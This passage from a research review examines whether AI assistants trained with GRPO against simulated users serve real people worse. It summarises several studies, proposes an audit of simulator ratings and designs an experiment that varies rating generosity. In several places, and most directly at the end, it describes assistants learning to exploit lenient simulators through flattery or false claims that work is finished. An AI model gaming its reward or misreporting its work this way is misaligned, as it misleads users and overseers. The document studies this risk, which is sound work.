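Before using a simulator's satisfaction as a reward, a developer can test whether it responds to quality as people do. None of the studies above carried out the whole test, but each step has a precedent:

1. **Set aside a human sample.** Use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another, with different people and tasks, to test it. Zhou and colleagues recommend this separation and suggest that the human sample cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks.
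2. **Build pairs of assistants.** Take a working assistant and damage copies of it in different ways, as ConvApparel's researchers did with their unhelpful agent. One copy could stop politely before the work is done, another could waste the user's time, and a third could do everything correctly but curtly. Include a mild fault as well, because training mostly compares attempts of similar quality.
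3. **Assign people at random** to the assistants, and have them rate their own conversations. Check independently whether each task succeeded.
4. **Run the simulator twice.** First have it rate the human conversations, so that both are judging the same thing. Then let it hold its own conversations with the same assistants, to include the effect of its own messages.
5. **Compare the simulator with people** on the average rating for each assistant, the difference between assistants, the false satisfaction rate and the share of ratings at the top of the scale.
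6. **Sample groups as training would.** Generate eight conversations from the same opening and count how many groups receive eight identical ratings.

An invented example shows why the audit needs several measures. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that always succeeds, another 100 use one that always fails, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as satisfied. The developer tests a simulator with its usual prompt and with an instruction to be demanding:

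| | People | Usual prompt | Demanding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, good assistant | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Average rating, bad assistant | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Satisfied after a success | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| False satisfaction rate | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Ratings of 5 | 28% | 73% | 10% |

With the demanding prompt, the simulator's overall average rating is almost the same as people's, its false satisfaction rate has halved, and few of its ratings are at the maximum. But it has become stricter with both the good assistant and the bad one, so it still separates them by only 0.4 points. A developer who checked only the average or the false satisfaction rate would miss this.

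Samples of this size are large enough to detect a problem this big. With 100 failed conversations, a false satisfaction rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the difference of 1.3 between the assistants has a margin of about 0.3. Detecting a milder problem would take many more people.

A developer who keeps changing the prompt until the simulator passes is also tuning it to the human sample, so the next test needs new people. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating their audit whenever the judge, the simulator or the set of agents changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. In training, the assistant changes with every update, so the developer should at least repeat the comparison on conversations with the trained assistant, because any habits it has learned from the simulator will be most common there.

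## Do assistants trained with agreeable simulators serve real people worse?

In the most direct test so far, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and then had 283 people use the resulting assistants. Training with an agreeable simulator did not make the assistant measurably worse for people, but it didn't make it better either. Training with a more realistic simulator did improve it.

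### One assistant, four simulators

Every copy started as the same 3-billion-parameter model and learned through GRPO from the scores of the same two external judges. Suh and colleagues built all four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model, so size and model family can't explain the differences between them. They first tested the assistants on WildBench, where an assistant writes one reply to a recorded conversation with a real user. Three language models that had no part in the training graded the replies, and a tie counts as half a win:

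| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing, invents the first message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, starts from a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained, starts from a real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the trained simulator led the one trained with the first role-player by 7.9 percentage points. Real first messages account for 3.0 of those points. The lead was still 4.9 points when both simulators started from real first messages and the role-player had no special personalities, so the messages a simulator writes later matter too.

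The personalities included an impatient user who skips pleasantries and demands quick answers, one who asks irrelevant questions, and one who types carelessly. All the conversations in a GRPO group had the same personality. Otherwise, the algorithm would have compared conversations with impatient and easier users, and penalised the assistant for being assigned the difficult one. The personalities made little difference. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of direct comparisons against the one trained without them, which is well within the margin of error.

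Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so chance could have affected the results. But when they repeated everything with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the five scores had the same order, ranging from 33.5% to 42.9%.

They also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote single replies to recorded conversations, and the usual judges scored them. On WildBench it met 61.0% of the requirements, about as many as the assistant trained with the trained simulator and more than any assistant trained with a role-playing one. This method has an advantage on WildBench because the test has the same format as the training. Still, a developer with only a role-playing simulator would have done better on this benchmark by not using it.

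### What people preferred

In the human study, participants recruited through Prolific wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked, chatting for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two of three assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

The three assistants were the untrained one, the one trained with the first role-playing simulator ("the role-play assistant"), and the one trained with the trained simulator ("the human-data assistant").

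| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-data against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Human-data against role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

The last interval leaves room for a small harm or a modest benefit from role-play.

The human study tested only the role-play assistant trained on invented first messages. The WildBench results suggest that a version trained on real ones would have done better, so we can't tell from the human study how much of the 57.3% comes from the simulator's later behaviour. The study also used writing tasks, which probably made the difference larger than it would be on other tasks. On WildBench, the gap between these two assistants was 12.9 points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing, with no significant gap for maths or programming.

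Participants often described the role-play assistant as thorough and polished but stiff and heavy on bullet points. They found the human-data assistant more personal and better at following the conversation, though its replies were sometimes too long. These complaints are about style. If the role-play assistant had learned to exploit an easily pleased user, one would expect complaints about flattery or false claims of success.

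It had little opportunity to learn that, because external judges set the reward and the simulators' own satisfaction was not part of it. The study therefore tests how a simulator's messages affect training, but not how its ratings do.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of agreeable messages. The trained simulator was closer to real users in sentiment, but also in message length, typing errors and when it ended conversations, which the role-players almost never did. Any of these differences could have helped the human-data assistant.

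### Improvements that depend on the simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was a second trained simulator, which learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The judges' scores, out of 100, were:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Role-play assistant | Human-data assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
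| First role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested both assistants only with the role-playing simulator would see a 0.2-point difference and conclude that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

The two kinds of simulator already differed by 7.6 points before any training, and the gap grew to 15.6 points for the role-play assistant. The additional 8 points could come from exploitation, if training favoured replies that only look good in conversations with a cooperative user. They could also arise without exploitation, if the assistant became good at serving clear, cooperative users and had no practice with anyone else. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

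Suh and colleagues suggest testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for testing with people. In their study, this method correctly favoured the human-data assistant. But the trained simulator also put the role-play assistant 12 points above the untrained assistant, an improvement that participants didn't notice. The simulated conversations covered many subjects besides writing, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The judges may also have rewarded thoroughness that people didn't care about.

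When the trained simulator played the user, the difference widened in longer conversations. Scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for an assistant that had trained with a role-player, even one that had started from real first messages. When a role-player was the user, the gap stayed about the same. In the human study, the human-data assistant's share of wins also tended to rise with each turn, although the results for individual turns are too imprecise to be sure. The study may understate this effect because both assistants always continued from the reply the participant had preferred, so the weaker one never had to continue from its own bad replies.

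#### The same comparison with agents

An experiment with agents suggests the same. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own 9-billion-parameter simulator. They had trained the simulator on real conversations and on people's reports of what they were thinking during them, and had also rewarded it for 13 realistic habits, such as hiding its real goal, changing its requirements along the way and refusing to clarify.

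They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1 and the other averaged 29.5, leading with all nine users by 1.5 to 4.6 points. These nine wins are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the same two agents took part in every comparison. If one of them had come from a lucky training run, it would have had an advantage every time. The comparison also leaves out the untrained agent, so it can't show whether training with GPT-5.5 did harm or only helped less.

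This experiment rewarded success at the task, so again no simulated user's rating was involved. No people used the agents.

Phan and colleagues also argue that commercial models make tasks much too easy when they play the user. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks with such users, compared with 63.6% with people. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% for people working with the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

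### Would more difficult users help?

If agreeable simulators give an assistant too little practice with difficult people, a developer might make the simulated users more difficult. Suh and colleagues tried this with their simulated personalities, which brought no clear benefit. In *RLVER*, where the reward is the simulated user's own emotion score, Wang and colleagues also trained an assistant with a more demanding simulated user. They concluded that harder users are not always better and that moderately difficult ones can give stronger results. One possible reason is that a user who is almost impossible to please gives every conversation a similarly low score, which provides GRPO with as little training signal as when every conversation gets the maximum.

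In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated one kind of difficulty, missing information. They let a cooperative simulator write its reply as usual, then gave each sentence a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". They didn't show the simulator which sentences had been replaced. The simulated user's goals, knowledge and mood stayed the same, as did the reward for completing the task. Prompting a simulator to be vague would have changed several of these at once.

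They used retail tasks from τ²-bench and booking tasks from a benchmark called ToolWOZ. The success rates of their 4-billion-parameter agents were:

| User in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

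The agent trained with incomplete replies handled them no better than the agent trained only with full ones. On τ²-bench, it also scored about 7 points lower when given full replies. Mixing complete and incomplete replies during training, or gradually removing more sentences from the replies, didn't clearly help either.

The results are too noisy to show that such practice is useless. Three training runs with the same settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. On τ²-bench with incomplete replies, a smaller, 2-billion-parameter agent succeeded 38.9% of the time after practice with incomplete replies and 33.3% after practice with full ones. Bao and colleagues treat this difference as noise, but noise this large could easily hide a real benefit of a few points.

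When a prompt warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions roughly five times as often when a reply was missing a sentence, but its success rate changed by less than two points.

A change to the learning algorithm was more successful. GRPO gives every agent reply in a conversation the same advantage, so a well-chosen question gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues' method has the agent write down what it needs and what is still missing, then compares replies from different conversations that reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way with incomplete user replies succeeded 76.8% of the time when tested with incomplete replies and 84.1% with full ones, compared with 72.0% and 78.7% for GRPO. This agent also had a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, which the GRPO agent didn't, so the improvement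 may not come entirely from how the method assigns credit.

Unhappy users provide information by complaining, whereas users whose sentences are lost provide less information without knowing it. The experiment therefore can't show that training with unhappy users would fail, but it does make it unsafe to assume that an assistant will learn to serve difficult users just because it trains with more of them.

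#### Larger simulators

A developer could also use a more capable model as the simulator. Suh and colleagues tried this with both kinds of simulator and measured the resulting assistants on WildBench:

| Simulator | Size (billion parameters) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, older model | 14 | 57.7% |
| Role-playing, newer model | 14 | 57.5% |
| Role-playing, newer model | 32 | 59.2% |
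| Trained | 7 | 60.7% |
| Trained | 14 | 61.5% |
| Trained | 32 | 64.8% |

They conclude that size helps trained simulators but not role-playing ones. The claim about role-playing simulators is slightly too strong, because the assistant from the newer 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one from its 14-billion-parameter counterpart 53.3% of the time, with a confidence interval that just excludes 50%. A larger role-player may therefore help a little, but the smallest trained simulator produced an assistant at least as good as the one from the largest role-player. People didn't test any of these additional assistants.

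### When the simulator's own ratings are the reward

The experiments by Suh, Phan and Bao used external judges or task success as the reward, so inflated ratings had no effect on them. Naous and colleagues did use the simulator's own ratings, and compared the results with those of a judge. Their trained simulator writes a private evaluation, including a rating, before each message. All the assistants had 1.5 billion parameters and the simulators 4 billion:

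| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.78% ± 0.17 |
| Role-playing | Its own ratings | 40.52% ± 0.24 |
| Role-playing | 14-billion-parameter judge | 39.79% ± 0.70 |
| Role-playing | 3-billion-parameter judge | 32.51% ± 0.94 |
| Trained, with evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.44% ± 0.63 |
| Trained, with evaluations | 14-billion-parameter judge | 41.08% ± 0.97 |
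| Trained, with evaluations | 3-billion-parameter judge | 34.82% ± 0.93 |

With both simulators, the simulator's own ratings did as well as the larger judge's. The margins cover only the variation across three tests of the finished assistant. Differences between training runs could be larger, so the leads of 0.7 and 0.4 points mean very little.

The smaller judge's results show that this test can detect a bad reward. Training on its scores improved the role-player's assistant by less than 4 points, while training on the role-player's own ratings improved it by almost 12. Those ratings correlated at only 0.24 with people's on SimulatorArena, yet they produced most of the improvement seen in this experiment. This is fairly good evidence that a prompted simulator's ratings needn't ruin training.

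This result isn't evidence that inflation is harmless, because Naous and colleagues didn't vary inflation. They changed which model gave the ratings, and they don't report how generous either model was compared with people. If the simulator and the judge were equally generous, the assistants trained on their ratings would turn out alike even if generosity had made both assistants worse. If the simulator was more generous by a constant amount, GRPO would have removed the difference.

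The set-up may also have hidden some harm. An assistant that meets only 29% of the requirements makes many obvious mistakes, which even a lenient user may rate lower. Averaging the ratings of three replies also made ties less common.

WildBench also can't show whether a user would eventually get what they wanted, because it tests only a single reply to a fixed conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies and had also written the evaluations that the trained simulator learned from. An assistant trained on the simulator's ratings may therefore have picked up Gemini's preferences, which would raise its score without necessarily helping people.

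Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with Suh and colleagues', but the two sets of results agree only in direction. Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench. Suh and colleagues' trained simulator gave an advantage of 5.1 points over role-play when judges set the reward and conversations began with real messages. In Naous and colleagues' study, an ordinary trained simulator, which only writes messages, gave an advantage of 0.8 points.

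Conversation length may explain some of this. Naous and colleagues stopped after three replies, and Suh and colleagues after at most five. If the harm from an unrealistic user builds up over time, as it did in Suh and colleagues' tests, shorter conversations would show less of it. Their simulators were also much larger.

A simulated user's opinion can help train an agent without being turned into a rating. Phan and colleagues had a separate model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then write advice on how the agent could have done better. Training gave more weight to words that the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the advice. This raised the average score across the nine simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1. Training also kept the reward for completing the task, so it never relied on the simulated user's opinion alone to distinguish success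 from failure.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether generous ratings harm people, researchers would have to change how generous the ratings are and nothing else. None of these studies did that. Researchers could let a simulator like the one Naous and colleagues trained write its rating and message as usual, then change only the rating. The rating influences the message, so if they instead prompted the simulator to be more generous, it would probably write nicer messages too, and they couldn't tell whether the ratings or the messages had affected the assistant.

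Several versions of the change would test different parts of the theory:

| Change to each rating | What GRPO should do |
|---|---|
| None | Provides the comparison |
| Add 1, with no maximum | Learn exactly the same, because the advantages don't change |
| Add 1, but never go above 5 | Learn less from good replies, because 4s and 5s become equal |
| Turn every 1, 2 and 3 into a 4 | Stop learning to avoid the worst replies |
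| Add 1 only if the reply is warm or flattering | Learn warmth, sometimes at the expense of substance |

The second version checks the set-up. If its assistants differ from the unchanged ones by more than repeated training runs differ from each other, something other than the ratings must be causing the difference.

These versions only make a simulator more generous than it already is. Making it as strict as people is harder, because even the best simulators' ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.4. On tasks with checkable results, researchers could lower some of the simulator's ratings after failures until its false satisfaction rate matched that of real users. They should also repeat the experiment with a stronger assistant, since a maximum rating matters more when most replies are good.

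If results varied as much as in Bao and colleagues' three repeated runs (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points), each version would need about 23 training runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two versions. At the roughly 600 GPU-hours per run that Suh and colleagues report, those 46 runs would take about 27,600 GPU-hours, compared with about 11,000 for all the training in their study. Using the simulator's own ratings would reduce this total, because no judge would have to run.

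People would then use the finished assistants for their own tasks. Researchers should randomly assign each participant to one assistant and spread participants over all the training runs, so that one unusually good run can't determine the result. Showing two replies side by side, as Suh and colleagues did, makes small differences easier to detect, but it also draws attention to faults that a person with only one assistant might miss, and those faults are the most likely to remain after training with a generous simulator.

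Testing assistants in separate conversations would require more people than comparing them side by side. Suh and colleagues compared them side by side with at least 90 participants per comparison and had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 360 participants per comparison.

The researchers would also have to measure more than satisfaction. If a false claim that the work is finished raises people's ratings as much as the simulator's, an assistant that has learned to make such claims will get excellent ratings from both. An independent check of the result would expose the false claim. A second rating a week later might also expose it, after the participant has sent the application or received the order.
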